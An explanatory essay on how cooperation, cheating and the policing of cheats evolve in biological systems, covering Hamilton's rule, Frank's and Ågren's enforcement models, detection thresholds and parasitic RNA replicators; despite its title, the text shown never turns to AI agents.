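# Cooperation, cheating and cheat detection in biological systems, and what they suggest for AI agents

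## What counts as cheating, and why cooperation invites it

In evolutionary biology, cooperation means that one living thing benefits another, and that the trait responsible evolved at least partly because of that benefit. Genes, cells and animals all cooperate. Bacteria release enzymes that digest food for their neighbours, worker bees raise the queen's young, and plants provide nectar to insects that carry their pollen. Helping usually puts the helper at some disadvantage, which variants can avoid by taking the benefits without helping. Biologists call these variants cheats. Natural selection ought to favour them wherever they turn up, yet some cooperative arrangements are more than a billion years old.

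What economists call a public-goods game shows why cooperation invites cheating. Ten players can each pay 1 into a common pot. The organiser triples the pot and divides it equally among all ten, whether or not they paid. If everyone pays, the pot grows from 10 to 30 and each player gets 3 back, a net gain of 2. If one player cheats by paying nothing, the pot grows from 9 to 27 and everyone receives 2.7. The cheat's net gain is 2.7, while the nine who paid gain 1.7 each. If all ten cheat, they all get 0.

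Each unit paid in returns only 0.3 to the player who paid it, so paying leaves that player 0.7 worse off whatever the others do. In any mixed group, a cheat finishes 1 ahead of a payer. With three payers and seven cheats, for example, each payer loses 0.1 and each cheat gains 0.9. Everyone does better when all pay than when nobody does, but no player can improve their own result by paying.

Organisms can cooperate and cheat without being able to think. When iron is scarce, cells of the bacterium *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* release siderophores, molecules that bind iron outside the cell. Siderophores are a public good, because the producers use resources to make them but any cell nearby can take up the iron-loaded molecules. Shou (2015) points out in *Acknowledging selection at sub-organismal levels resolves controversy on pro-cooperation mechanisms* that a mutant that makes none still gets iron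 and outcompetes the producers around it. The strategy that yields more offspring becomes more common without any cell choosing it. *War and peace*, an article on social behaviour among infectious microbes, attributes the spread of cheats to cooperators sharing the benefit indiscriminately. It likens the resulting decline of the whole population to the tragedy of the commons, in which users acting in their own interest ruin a shared resource.

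### Cooperation and cheating defined

*Social semantics* (West, Griffin and Gardner, 2007) defines cooperation as behaviour that benefits another individual and that selection favours at least partly because of that benefit. This excludes useful side effects. In the paper's example, an elephant's dung feeds a dung beetle, but elephants did not evolve to produce dung for the sake of beetles. Similarly, two bacterial species do not cooperate merely by living on each other's waste, but one of them does cooperate if it evolves to release more waste because a better-fed neighbour sends more back.

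Under this definition, the helper may gain or lose by helping. West and colleagues call it mutual benefit when both sides gain over a lifetime, and altruism when helping leaves the helper with fewer offspring.

In the loosest sense, cheating means contributing less than a fair share while standing to gain from what others contribute. *Toward an evolutionary definition of cheating* (Ghoul, Griffin and West, 2014) proposes a stricter, formal definition with two conditions. First, the trait must increase the cheat's inclusive fitness and reduce the cooperator's. Inclusive fitness counts an individual's effect on its own reproduction and, weighted by relatedness, on that of its relatives. Second, the gain and the loss must occur because the cooperator directs help to the cheat that was intended for a different recipient. A hawk that eats a sparrow meets the first condition but not the second,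 because the hawk isn't receiving help intended for another recipient.

Some biologists object to the words "intended" and "cheat" because they seem to imply a mind. Ghoul and colleagues defend this vocabulary by treating the individual as a maximising agent. On this view, natural selection leads organisms to act as if they were trying to maximise inclusive fitness, so the language of purpose can serve as shorthand for what selection has favoured. A bacterium that has lost its siderophore gene is a cheat in this sense, even though it has no intentions.

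They then sort cheats by four distinctions:

- whether the cheat had the option of cooperating. A cleaner fish that bites its client's flesh could have eaten the client's parasites.
- whether the cheat deceives anyone. The siderophore mutant does not: it takes up what is there.
- whether the victim belongs to the cheat's own species. The mutant's does, the cleaner fish's does not.
- whether cheating is facultative or obligate, that is, whether the individual can switch it on and off. The fish can; a cell that has lost the gene cannot.

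What could stop a cheat depends partly on whether it can change its behaviour. The threat of losing future cooperation may change how a facultative cheat behaves, but it has no effect on a mutant that can only cheat. Removing the mutant still works.

Contributing less than others does not by itself make an individual a cheat. A half-starved bird may bring little food to a nest it shares, but if it also leaves fewer descendants than its companions, selection will not spread its behaviour, so the behaviour does not threaten cooperation. *Cheaters must prosper* (Jones, Afkhami and colleagues, 2015) makes this point about partnerships between species. It reports that most researchers in that field regard cheating as both common and highly damaging, but that the definitions in use do not reliably identify the behaviour that would spread. It proposes a definition based on relative fitness, under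 which a cheat has to do better than the partners that cooperate. A field biologist therefore needs to measure fitness as well as contributions to show that cheating has occurred.

*The evolution of manipulative cheating* describes the standard assumption that individuals cheat in two ways, by investing less in what the group produces or by taking a larger share of it. Slime moulds illustrate the second. When these amoebae starve, they gather into a stalk topped with spores. The stalk cells die, and a lineage can cheat by forming more than its share of the spores.

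### Hamilton's rule

The oldest general answer to the puzzle concerns who receives the help. In 1964 the biologist W. D. Hamilton showed that selection favours a costly act of helping when

*rb* > *c*,

where *c* is the cost to the helper in lifetime offspring, *b* is the benefit to the recipient in the same currency, and *r* is the relatedness between them. A gene that makes its carrier help can spread if enough of the help reaches other copies of the same gene.

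Relatedness, *r*, measures how much more alike two partners are, at the gene in question, than two random members of the population. Suppose each individual has one copy of the gene and a tenth of the population carries the helping version. If a carrier's partner is a random stranger, the partner also carries that version with probability 0.1, and *r* is 0. If the partner is a clone, the probability is 1 and *r* is 1. At *r* = 0.5, the value for full siblings, the probability is 0.55, halfway between the stranger and the clone. Selection then favors helping a sibling when the sibling gains more than twice what the helper loses.

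If the ten players' winnings stand for offspring, the rule applies to them too. A payer gives up 0.7 and provides 0.3 to each of the nine others, or 2.7 in all. Selection favours paying when 2.7*r* exceeds 0.7, which requires *r* to be above roughly 0.26. Ten full siblings are related closely enough for this, but ten first cousins, at 0.125, are not. Among strangers *r* is zero, so selection does not favour paying however large the benefit to the others.

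Kin need not recognise each other for this to work. Hamilton noted that individuals may direct help at relatives, or may simply not move far, so that the neighbours they help indiscriminately tend to be relatives. In Shou's example of what grouping alone can do, six cooperators and six cheats form two groups of six. A cooperator leaves one offspring and enables every other member of its group to leave one more, while a cheat leaves two and helps nobody. A group of one cooperator and five cheats produces 1 cooperator and 15 cheats in the next generation. A group of five cooperators and one cheat produces 25 cooperators and 7 cheats. The cooperators' share falls within both groups, from 1/6 to 1/16 and from 5/6 to 25/32, but rises across the whole population from 6/12 to 26/48, because the more cooperative group grows to twice the size of the other.

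The Price equation, an identity used throughout evolutionary theory, separates the two effects. The larger growth of the cooperative group contributes +2.67 and the losses within groups contribute −1.67. The sum, +1, equals the average final group size (24) multiplied by the rise in the overall share of cooperators (about 0.042). If the same twelve individuals form two groups with three cooperators each, the between-group term is zero and cooperators fall to 18 in 48. For cooperators to increase their share, the groups must differ in their proportion of cooperators, which means that cooperators must meet each other more often than they would by chance.

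### Alliances of relatives and of non-relatives

Living things are built from alliances of this kind, one inside another. Genes that could once copy themselves separately now share genomes. Complex cells contain mitochondria, which descend from free-living bacteria. Cells make up bodies, and in some insects individuals form colonies whose workers hardly reproduce. Biologists call the steps that produced these levels major transitions. At each step, units that used to reproduce alone came to depend on a larger whole, but a unit could still gain by reproducing at the expense of the rest.

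*Enforcement is central to the evolution of cooperation* (Ågren, Davies and Foster, 2019) reviews the whole range of cooperation and uses the biologist David Queller's distinction between fraternal alliances, which join relatives of one species, and egalitarian alliances, which join partners that are not related in Hamilton's sense. Examples of egalitarian partners are different genes in a genome, or a host and the bacteria it houses.

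| Alliance | Partners | Relatives? | An example of cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genome | Genes | No | A stretch of DNA inserts extra copies of itself |
| Complex cell | Nucleus and mitochondria or chloroplasts | No | A mitochondrion biases its own transmission |
| Body | Cells | Yes | A cancer cell divides without restraint |
| Insect colony | Queen and workers | Yes | A worker lays eggs of her own |
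| Partnership between species | For example, plant and pollinator | No | An insect takes nectar and carries no pollen |

Hamilton's rule doesn't explain cooperation in the egalitarian rows. A bean plant that sacrifices itself for its root bacteria passes on no bean genes through them, so cooperation in these cases has to benefit the partner that provides it. A shared fate can supply some of that benefit, since genes in one cell all die if the cell dies, but Ågren and colleagues argue that it supplies less than biologists often assume. Sex carries genes into new lineages every generation, and a selfish gene can spread this way even while it harms each carrier.

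Relatedness has limits in the fraternal rows too. The cells of a body start out as clones, with *r* at its maximum. When a mutation makes a cell differ from its neighbours at the gene that governs cooperation, the old relatedness no longer holds for that cell and its descendants.

### Holding cheats down with and without detection

Relatedness restrains cheating because the victims carry the cheat's own genes. A second kind of restraint is structural suppression, in which compartments, inheritance or physical space are arranged so that cheating brings no gain, without any need to identify cheats. In most species, for example, offspring inherit mitochondria from only one parent. The other parent's mitochondria are excluded whether or not they are selfish, so a selfish mitochondrion has little to gain by outcompeting those from the other parent. The third kind is enforcement that depends on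 detection, in which a cue distinguishes cheats from cooperators and they receive different responses. The first two kinds overlap in practice. For example, founding each group from a single cell is a structural arrangement that produces high relatedness.

Shou's review describes a community of engineered yeast in which spatial structure protected cooperators from cheats. One strain needed adenine and released lysine, and its cooperative partner needed lysine and released adenine. A cheating strain also needed lysine but released nothing, which let it grow faster than the cooperative partner when nutrients were plentiful. Both could take up the lysine, and the strain that released it had no way to favour either. On a solid surface, the two cooperating strains intermingled and grew into tall mounds, while the cheats ended up at the edges and grew poorly because they had no adenine-releasing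 neighbours to feed the cells that supplied their lysine. When the experimenters kept mixing the community, so that no cell had lasting neighbours, the cheats gained the advantage.

In partner fidelity feedback, a cheat suffers because the partner it exploits does poorly. In partner choice, an individual cooperates preferentially with cooperative partners. Partner choice doesn't require a brain. A yeast cell with sticky proteins on its surface binds better to other sticky cells than to cells that save resources by not making the proteins, and this fixed response is enough to separate the two.

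The two are sometimes hard to tell apart. Yucca plants abort flowers in which the offspring of cheating moths predominate. Some researchers read this as choice by the plant. Others reply that overloading damages a flower, and that flowers also drop when an experimenter injures them. Shou thinks both can be right because they describe different levels. The plant discriminates among the larvae it carries, while each flower and its larvae survive or die together. She also suggests a test, which is to put a cheat and a cooperator in equivalent positions and see whether the benefit still goes preferentially to the cooperator. The system discriminates if it does, but not if nearness alone determines who benefits.

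A system that distinguishes cheats from cooperators can raise a false alarm, acting against a cooperator, or miss a cheat. For a given cue, responding to weaker evidence catches more cheats but also harms more cooperators. The cue itself becomes less reliable when cheats evolve to resemble cooperators. Structural suppression avoids both errors because it doesn't try to distinguish the two, but it has other drawbacks. For example, inheriting mitochondria from only one parent discards the other parent's mitochondria even when nothing is wrong with them.

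### The strong claim

*Enforcement is central to the evolution of cooperation* leaves room for cooperation that lasts without anything detecting and removing cheats. Ågren and colleagues accept that some conflicts are never expressed or resolve themselves, that others do little damage, and that cooperation among microbes seems to depend on relatedness more than in perhaps any other system. They also define enforcement broadly, as any action that evolved at least partly to reduce selfish behaviour in an alliance. Much of what they call enforcement, such as the inheritance of mitochondria from only one parent, therefore works without detecting cheats. Even so, the paper comes closer than the other works discussed here to the conclusion that the public-goods game might suggest, that cooperation lasts only where something detects cheats and removes them.

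Their review also points out a difficulty in refuting the strong claim. Effective enforcement leaves few cheats to observe, so a peaceful group may be a heavily policed one. Experimenters can get round this by creating cheats. When they prevented helpers among superb fairy-wrens, small Australian birds, from helping at the nest, the breeding males punished those helpers. Nobody would have seen this punishment in a group where all the helpers helped. A sound counterexample needs cheats that actually arise and would profit in other conditions, and evidence that nothing in the system treats them differently. The yeast community meets these requirements, but its growth on a laboratory surface does not show that it would persist over evolutionary time.

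## When it pays to detect and suppress cheats

Restraining a cheat uses time, energy or food that could have gone to reproduction, and it can also cause injury. Like a gene for helping, a gene for restraining cheats therefore spreads only if its carriers and their relatives gain more than they lose. Models of this problem track two traits that evolve together: how selfishly individuals behave and how much they invest in stopping one another.

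### Frank's model of mutual policing

Frank (1995), in *Mutual policing and repression of competition in the evolution of cooperative groups*, asked how the first replicating molecules could have formed cooperative groups when parasites among them could take the benefits without contributing. His model applies to any group whose members compete for a common resource. Each member has a level of selfishness, *z*, which is its effort to take more than an equal share, and a level of policing, *a*, which is its investment in preventing such competition. The capitals *Z* and *A* stand for the group averages, and *c* for the cost of policing. A member's fitness is

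*w* = [*A* − *ca* + (1 − *A*)*z*/*Z*] × [1 − (1 − *A*)*Z*].

The first bracket is the member's share of the resource, minus what it spends on policing. Policing removes a fraction *A* of the resource from competition, and the members share that fraction equally. They compete for the rest, and each wins in proportion to its selfishness relative to the group average. The second bracket is the group's output, which falls as unpoliced selfishness rises.

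When nobody polices, the formula reduces to *w* = (*z*/*Z*)(1 − *Z*). Extra selfishness raises a member's share, but it also comes with a higher group average, because relatives carry the same gene. For each unit of extra *z*, the average rises by *r*. Here *r* is relatedness to the whole group, the individual itself included, so among *n* non-relatives it equals 1/*n* instead of zero. When all members are alike, a unit of extra selfishness gains (1 − *Z*)/*Z*, and a unit rise in the group average loses 1/*Z*. The two effects balance when (1 − *Z*)/*Z* = *r*/*Z*, so selfishness settles at

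*Z* = 1 − *r*.

Average fitness then equals *r*. The members of a clone do not compete, while in a group of ten non-relatives competition destroys nine-tenths of what the group could have produced.

Now suppose that a mutant invests a little in policing. With everyone equally selfish, the formula becomes *w* = (1 − *ca*)[1 − (1 − *A*)*Z*]. A unit of policing costs the mutant a fraction *c* of its fitness, or *c*(1 − *Z*). It also goes with a rise of *r* in the group's average policing, which rescues *rZ* of output. Policing spreads when *rZ* is greater than *c*(1 − *Z*). Substituting *Z* = 1 − *r* turns this into *r*(1 − *r*) > *cr*, or

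*c* < 1 − *r*.

The step before the substitution shows that policing is more likely to be worthwhile when there is more selfishness to suppress. *The evolution of competition and policing* derives the condition for a policing gene to increase in families of full siblings, and that condition is also easier to meet when there is more selfishness.

At *r* = 0.25, selfishness settles at 0.75, average fitness is 0.25, and policing can spread if *c*, the fraction of fitness lost per unit of policing, is below 0.75. If *c* = 0.5, a mutant that invests 0.1 in policing loses 5% of its fitness. But it raises average policing in its group by 0.025, which lifts output from 0.25 to about 0.269, so its fitness is 0.255, slightly higher than that of its rivals in other groups. At *r* = 0.75, the same mutant does worse than its rivals. Output rises by the same amount, from 0.75 to about 0.769, but 5% of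 this higher fitness is a bigger loss, and the mutant's fitness falls to 0.730.

This is why low relatedness favours policing in the model. Close relatives already restrain themselves, so they have little selfishness to suppress and a lot to lose by putting resources into policing. Members of a group with low relatedness do so badly that they lose little even by putting a lot of resources into policing. Frank (1996) called the result surprising.

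If selfishness readjusts as policing rises, the same inequality determines whether more policing is beneficial, however much there already is. Policing therefore either never starts or increases until it is complete. Members of a fully policed group have fitness 1 − *c*, which at *r* = 0.25 and *c* = 0.5 is twice their fitness without policing.

They do not necessarily become less selfish, though. As policing shrinks the part of the resource that is open to competition, competing does less harm to the group, and in this example *Z* climbs from 0.75 towards 6. *Repression of Competition and the Evolution of Cooperation* (Frank, 2003) compares such a group to a deep-sea fish, whose internal pressure makes it explode at the surface. If policing suddenly failed, competition at that level would wreck the group. The later paper adds the assumption that being selfish harms the selfish member. Heavy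 policing can then make selfishness decline, because selfish efforts harm the members who make them and win them nothing.

Policing in this model protects part of the resource from all members, selfish or not. No member needs to know who is selfish, so the formula applies to structural suppression at least as well as to detection.

### The cost of policing and the damage it repairs

El Mouden, West and Gardner (2010), in *The enforcement of cooperation by policing*, relaxed two of Frank's assumptions. One is that policing reduces an individual's fitness by less when selfishness dominates. This follows from Frank's formula because policing removes a fraction of the individual's fitness, which is lower in a selfish group. But an animal injured while restraining a rival might lose just as many offspring in a badly functioning group as in a productive one. They found that without this assumption,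 selection favours policing only at intermediate relatedness.

A small change to Frank's formula shows how this can happen. If each unit of policing takes a fixed amount *c* off final fitness, policing spreads only when *r*(1 − *r*) > *c*. The left side peaks at 0.25 when *r* = 0.5 and falls to zero at *r* = 0 and *r* = 1. If *c* is 0.1, policing spreads only when *r* is between about 0.11 and 0.89. A group of ten non-relatives has *r* = 0.1, just below that range, although in Frank's version policing would spread among them for any *c* below 0.9. Policing fails to spread at low relatedness because most of its benefit goes to individuals that do not carry the gene, and at high relatedness because there is little selfishness to suppress.

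The other assumption is that policing can make up for everything the group loses through selfishness, so in Frank's formula complete policing restores full output however hard the members compete. When El Mouden and colleagues dropped this assumption, policing never became complete. The formula again suggests a reason. Suppose selfish members waste some of the group's resources even when policing denies them any gain. As policing approaches completion, selfishness brings almost no advantage but still harms the group, including the selfish member and its relatives, so selection reduces selfishness. Policing then has very little left to repair but still burdens the members that do it, so selection reduces policing too before it becomes complete.

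El Mouden and colleagues also found that large groups and competition among kin disfavour policing. A well-policed group that produces more offspring gains less if those offspring mainly compete with their own relatives for places to live. Once established, policing persisted under some conditions in which it could not have spread when rare. A species that polices today may therefore have begun doing so in smaller groups or under weaker competition than it has now.

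The correction weakens Frank's most striking prediction, that policing should evolve most easily among the least related individuals. His basic argument still holds, because policing can spread when the harm to the policer's fitness is small enough and the policer or its kin receive enough of the benefit.

### Models from protocells to pollinators

Ågren and colleagues wanted a theory that covered all levels of life, and Frank's model had been criticized on the grounds that its assumptions made policing especially likely. They first planned a review without mathematics. In an account of the work, Ågren recalls that they initially expected shared interests to explain most cooperation between non-relatives, and that a referee then told them to stop making vague arguments and produce some models.

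Their definition of enforcement starts from the selfishness that one individual experiences from its partners:

*y*(*a*) = Σ *βᵢ*(*a*)*zᵢ*(*a*).

Here *zᵢ* is the selfishness of partner *i*, *βᵢ* is how strongly the individual interacts with that partner, *a* is the individual's investment in enforcement, and the sum runs over all partners. The investment counts as enforcement if raising *a* lowers *y* and if it evolved at least partly because it has this effect. This last condition excludes behaviour that limits selfishness only as a by-product.

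In the formula, an enforcer can lower *y* in two ways. It can change the weights *βᵢ* by interacting less with selfish partners, or it can change the behaviour *zᵢ* of the partners it has. Suppose a host gives equal weight to two bacterial strains with selfishness 0.8 and 0.2, so that *y* is 0.5. If it shifts the weights to 0.2 and 0.8, *y* falls to 0.32. If it keeps the weights equal but halves the selfishness of the worse strain, *y* falls to 0.3. The bobtail squid uses the first method by keeping bacteria that produce too little light out of its light organ. Workers of the ant *Dinoponera quadriceps* use the second by physically holding back a nestmate that challenges the breeding female.

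Changing the weights lowers *y* only if the enforcer shifts them away from the more selfish partners, which requires some way to tell partners apart. The second route can work without telling them apart, because an arrangement that lowers every *zᵢ* also lowers *y*.

Ågren and colleagues built six models, each around a particular biological case.

| System | Selfish behaviour | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|
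| Replicating molecules in a protocell, a simple precursor of a cell | A molecule copies itself faster | Molecules inhibit one another's copying |
| A cell formed when two equal-sized sex cells fuse | Symbionts from the two parents compete, at a cost to the cell | Genes in the nucleus let only one parent's symbionts pass on |
| An early multicellular organism | A mutant cell becomes cancerous | Cells limit the effect of their own mutations, for example by dying |
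| An animal group | A member reproduces at the group's expense | Members punish those that reproduce a lot |
| A host and its symbionts | A symbiont reproduces instead of helping | The host imposes a cost on it |
| A plant and its pollinators | An insect takes nectar without pollinating | The flower makes robbery fail |

They first ran each model without enforcement, and in every case selfishness that damaged the larger whole evolved. They then allowed enforcement to evolve, varying its cost and one other quantity, such as relatedness or the rate of cancerous mutation. Enforcement evolved in all six systems over a wide range of values and reduced selfishness. Higher costs made it less likely to evolve, or less effective where it did, most visibly between plants and pollinators.

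In the protocell model, shared fate alone produced little cooperation among the molecules. However, it favoured molecules that inhibited the copying of others, because these inhibitors also depended on the protocell. High levels of cooperation evolved under this inhibition.

These results show that enforcement can evolve under many conditions, but not how often real organisms meet those conditions. Enforcement also doesn't have to involve detection, since a flower's shape alone can keep out nectar robbers.

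Two behavioural biologists, Engelhardt and Taborsky (2020), replied that the definition was too broad in *Broad definitions of enforcement are unhelpful for understanding evolutionary mechanisms of cooperation*. They accepted that enforcement is central to cooperation, but argued that in everyday language the word means manipulating another by force, for the actor's benefit and at the other's expense. They also thought it essential to distinguish enforcement that harms a partner from enforcement that helps or rewards it.

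Ågren, Davies and Foster answered in *Reply to* that the everyday definition is too vague for biology, because it would also cover predators and parasites. On the second objection, they pointed out that their review had given examples of both kinds, and they argued that the two can have the same evolutionary effect on cooperation. For example, a host can increase its share of helpful bacteria by feeding them or by poisoning the others.

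The reply is persuasive about the direction of selection on the bacteria. But the distinction between punishment and reward still matters for the enforcer, because punishment takes few resources once cheats are rare, whereas an enforcer that relies on rewards must provide them to every cooperator.

### Who pays for enforcement

When several individuals could enforce cooperation, each does best if the others do it. Benefiting from others' policing without doing any is called second-order free riding. Kaiping, Sluckin and Cox (2015), in *Structured populations facilitate cooperation in policed Public Goods Games*, describe peer punishment as a second public good, subject to the same tragedy of the commons as the first.

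The ten-player game from the previous section illustrates this under their payoff rules. Suppose two players cheat, four contribute without punishing, and four contribute and punish. The eight contributions triple to 24, so each player receives 2.4. Each cheat is fined 3 times the proportion of punishers in the group, or 1.2, and each punisher loses 0.5 times the proportion of cheats, or 0.1. The cheats then end up with 1.2, the punishers with 1.3, and the players who contribute but do not punish with 1.4. Punishment has made cheating the worst choice, but punishers still do worse than contributors who leave punishment to others. If the more profitable strategies spread, the number of punishers falls. Once they make up less than a third of the group, the expected fine is smaller than the contribution a cheat saves, so cheating is again more profitable than contributing.

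The problem remains even when nobody intends to cheat. In the model of Kaiping and colleagues, cooperators occasionally fail to contribute by mistake, so punishers keep using resources to punish them, which leaves the punishers at a constant disadvantage. Without mutation, universal cheating is the only evolutionarily stable outcome.

A direct benefit to the enforcer can change this. Frank's 2003 paper includes a model of ostracism with two periods. Cooperators can pay to expel selfish members after the first period and then live in a more cooperative group during the second. Policing spreads from zero when

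*c* < *K*(*d* − *r*)/(1 − *d*),

where *c* is the cost of policing, *d* the cost of cooperating, and *K* the importance of the second period relative to the first. For ten non-relatives (*r* = 0.1) and a cost of cooperation of 0.2, policing must cost less than 0.125 if the periods matter equally. If the second period matters ten times as much, the limit rises to 1.25. A long future together makes expelling a cheat worthwhile even among strangers.

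Within any one group, a cooperator that leaves the expelling to others still does better than one that helps. Policing can spread only because groups with more policers are more productive, and Frank says this only partly overcomes second-order free riding. The benefit that returns to a policer is proportional to relatedness, *r*, which is small in a large group of non-relatives. Kinship therefore directs more of the benefit of policing to carriers of the gene, but it also reduces the selfishness that makes policing worthwhile.

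Grouping can help in a similar way even when kin don't recognise one another. Kaiping and colleagues divided their population into islands connected by migration, and fitter individuals were more likely to spread. Cheats did better than cooperators and punishers on each island, but cooperation remained common overall because cooperative islands contributed more migrants, much as in Shou's example of the two groups of six. Dividing the population had the strongest effect of the changes they tested. Compulsory payments from cooperators to punishers helped slightly, but voluntary payments did worse. Forcing cheats to contribute helped cooperation in a single mixed population but hindered it when groups competed.

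Policing can also benefit some individuals when resources are unequal. Frank extended his policing model to this case. If policing has a cost of *c* for an average individual, its effective cost for one with *k* times the average resources is *c*/*k*. Suppose that *c* is 0.8 and that policing is beneficial only when its effective cost is below 0.75. An average individual gains nothing by policing, but one with a fifth more resources has an effective cost of about 0.67 and can benefit. Frank found that even small differences in resources shift most of the policing to the members with more, while those with less soon stop.

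A host with thousands of symbionts is an extreme case because it receives the benefits of controlling them and has no fellow enforcers to exploit its efforts. Frank notes an exception, in which a host could randomize which symbionts pass to new hosts so that they would gain nothing by competing. The symbionts would evolve to compete less only after many generations, so the host that spent resources on randomizing them would not benefit immediately. The trait would need another advantage to spread, such as competition between groups of related hosts that share symbionts. Structural suppression, like policing, can therefore raise the question of which individuals will bear the burden.

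The remaining remedy is to reduce the burden on enforcers. Ågren and colleagues suggest that many forms of enforcement may arise in a cooperative system over evolutionary time until one appears that places little burden on the enforcer, sometimes by adapting a feature that evolved for another purpose. A fine that goes to the punisher can offset the burden entirely or leave the punisher better off. Among people, coordination can also reduce the burden. Boyd, Gintis and Bowles, in *Coordinated Punishment of Defectors Sustains Cooperation and Can Proliferate When Rare*, observe that people often gang up on free riders and punish them when the benefits outweigh the losses, while earlier models had assumed that each punisher acts alone.

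### How strong the evidence against a cheat must be

In Frank's ostracism model, policers expel only selfish members. Real cues are less reliable, and acting on them can harm cooperators by mistake, which the models so far leave out.

Let *p* be the proportion of cheats among the partners an individual meets. Let *F* be the cost of a false alarm, and *M* the cost of a miss, meaning the loss that acting against the cheat would have prevented. After observing a cue, the individual does better to act when the expected cost of a miss is greater than the expected cost of a false alarm:

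*M* × P(cheat | cue) > *F* × P(cooperator | cue).

The vertical bar means "given", so P(cheat | cue) is the probability that a partner showing the cue is a cheat. By Bayes' rule, this probability is proportional to *p* × P(cue | cheat), and the probability that the partner is a cooperator is proportional to (1 − *p*) × P(cue | cooperator). Substituting these and rearranging gives the threshold:

P(cue | cheat) / P(cue | cooperator) > (1 − *p*)*F* / (*pM*).

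The left side, called the likelihood ratio, measures how much more often cheats show the cue than cooperators do. If half of all partners are cheats and the two errors are equally harmful, any ratio above 1 justifies acting. If one partner in a hundred is a cheat, the ratio must exceed 0.99/0.01, or 99.

Even a seemingly accurate cue can easily fall short of this. Suppose 90% of cheats show it and only 5% of cooperators do, a ratio of 18. Among 10,000 partners of whom 1% cheat, the cue picks out 90 cheats and 495 cooperators. Acting on it would harm more than five cooperators for every cheat caught. It becomes worth using when missing a cheat does at least 5.5 times as much harm as a false alarm, or when cheats make up more than about 5% of partners. Adding a second, independent cue of the same quality would also be enough, because the ratios multiply to 324 for partners that show both.

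The biologist H. Kern Reeve applied the same reasoning to animal recognition in 1989. In his acceptance-threshold model, an animal such as a guard at a nest entrance compares a newcomer's cues with an internal template and rejects the newcomer if the mismatch is too large. Some acceptable newcomers match the template less well than some unacceptable ones, so any cut-off will wrongly accept some newcomers, wrongly reject others, or do both. The best cut-off depends on how often the guard meets each kind and how much harm each mistake does. A guard should become more permissive when intruders are rare and stricter when they are common or especially harmful.

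Suppose that mismatch follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 for acceptable newcomers and on 3 for intruders. When the two kinds are equally common and the errors equally harmful, the best cut-off is halfway, at 1.5, and the guard misjudges about 7% of each kind. When intruders are only 1% of arrivals, the best cut-off rises to about 3.03, where the likelihood ratio reaches 99. The guard then rejects about one acceptable newcomer in 800 but admits just over half of the intruders. Keeping the cut-off at 1.5 would catch 93 of every 100 intruders but would also reject about 660 of the 9,900 acceptable newcomers that arrive with them.

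An enforcer that catches cheats effectively makes them rarer, and it then needs stronger evidence before acting against the next suspect. Unless better cues evolve or missing a cheat does great harm, the enforcer's best response eventually lets many of the remaining cheats through. Detection can therefore keep cheating rare without eliminating it, even when the enforcer uses its cues as well as possible.

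## Copying molecules and their parasites

Cheating needs only template molecules and a shared means of copying them, whereas an enforcer has to read a cue and respond to it. Many researchers think that early life depended on RNA, a chain of nucleotides that can both carry genetic information and fold into a catalyst. Suppose that one kind of RNA copies other RNA chains, including those of its own kind. *Primitive Compartmentalization for the Sustainable Replication of Genetic Molecules* explains why cheats soon follow. Most mutations that damage such a molecule destroy its ability to copy others but leave it usable as a template, so the others go on copying it and get nothing back. The mutant no longer needs the sequence that made its ancestor a catalyst, so it can lose that sequence and become shorter. Shorter chains usually take less time to copy.

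Researchers call the mutant a parasite and the molecule it depends on a host. The copying is a public good, and the parasite is a cheat.

### Spiegelman's experiment

*An Extracellular Darwinian Experiment with a Self-Duplicating Nucleic Acid Molecule* (Mills, Peterson and Spiegelman, 1967) showed how strongly selection can favour short molecules. The experimenters used the RNA of Qβ, a virus that infects bacteria, and its replicase, the enzyme that copies this RNA. The test tube already contained the enzyme, so the RNA did not have to infect a cell or encode any proteins to be copied. They let the enzyme work for 20 minutes, then used a small sample of the product to start the next tube. They made 74 such transfers, shortening the copying time in steps to 5 minutes to favour the molecules that the enzyme finished copying first.

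RNA capable of infecting bacteria disappeared after the fourth transfer. By the 74th, the molecules had lost 83% of their original length. The enzyme now produced 2.6 times as much RNA material in the same time and, because each molecule was shorter, about 15 times as many molecules. According to *Constructive Approaches for Understanding the Origin of Self-Replication and Evolution*, the final RNA had lost all its genes but kept the sequence that the replicase recognises.

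Some later accounts exaggerate the loss. *Viruses and Evolution*, for example, describes a reduction from 4,217 nucleotides to 218, a loss of 95%. A loss of 83% would leave about 720 nucleotides.

The short RNA was not a cheat in the full sense, because the experimenters, not other RNAs, supplied the enzyme. If the enzyme has to come from RNA in the same tube, a short molecule that displaces the other RNAs also removes the source of the enzyme that copies it.

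This can happen quickly even when the parasite starts very rare. Suppose its growth rate exceeds the host's by 1 per unit of time. The ratio of parasites to hosts then grows as *e*^*t*, where *t* is the time elapsed. Starting from one in a million, the parasite becomes as common as the host when *e*^*t* = 1,000,000, or *t* = ln 1,000,000 ≈ 13.8. After about 28 units, it outnumbers the host by a million to one. Starting from one in a billion would delay the takeover by only about 7 units.

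### The hypercycle and its weakness

Early replicators could benefit from cooperating despite this danger. The chemist Manfred Eigen pointed out in 1971 that copying errors limit how much information one molecule can preserve. If each nucleotide has a 1% chance of error, 37% of the copies of a 100-nucleotide chain are perfect, but only about 4 in 100,000 copies of a 1,000-nucleotide chain are. A good copying enzyme would reduce the errors, but its gene might be too long to preserve without the enzyme.

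Eigen and Peter Schuster proposed in the 1970s that several short molecules could together carry the information. In their hypercycle, molecule 1 helps copy molecule 2, molecule 2 helps copy molecule 3, and so on until the last helps copy the first. Without these links, the kind that multiplied fastest would displace the rest. The links make each kind's growth depend on how much there is of the kind before it, so every kind needs the others.

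The ring is vulnerable when a member mutates. Each copy of molecule 2 multiplies at a rate *kx*₁, where *x*₁ is the amount of molecule 1 and *k* measures how well molecule 2 uses molecule 1's help. A mutant with a higher *k* replaces the original whether or not it helps molecule 3. If it gives no help, molecule 3 declines and the ring breaks. A mutant that helps molecule 3 more gains no advantage over other versions of molecule 2, because they all share equally in any benefit that comes back around the ring. The biologist John Maynard Smith pointed out this problem in 1979.

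Molecules might evolve to inhibit one another's copying, as in Ågren and colleagues' protocell model, but two other remedies require no new ability from the molecules.

### Spatial structure and compartments

One remedy is to limit mixing. In 1991 Maarten Boerlijst and Paulien Hogeweg simulated hypercycles on a surface where molecules interacted only with their neighbours. The molecules formed rotating spirals that spread outwards from their centres. A parasite that arose away from a centre drifted to the edge with its descendants and died out, though it would have destroyed the same hypercycle in a stirred solution. *On the Origin of DNA Genomes* adds that parasites can help greater complexity evolve once spatial patterns prevent them from driving the whole system extinct.

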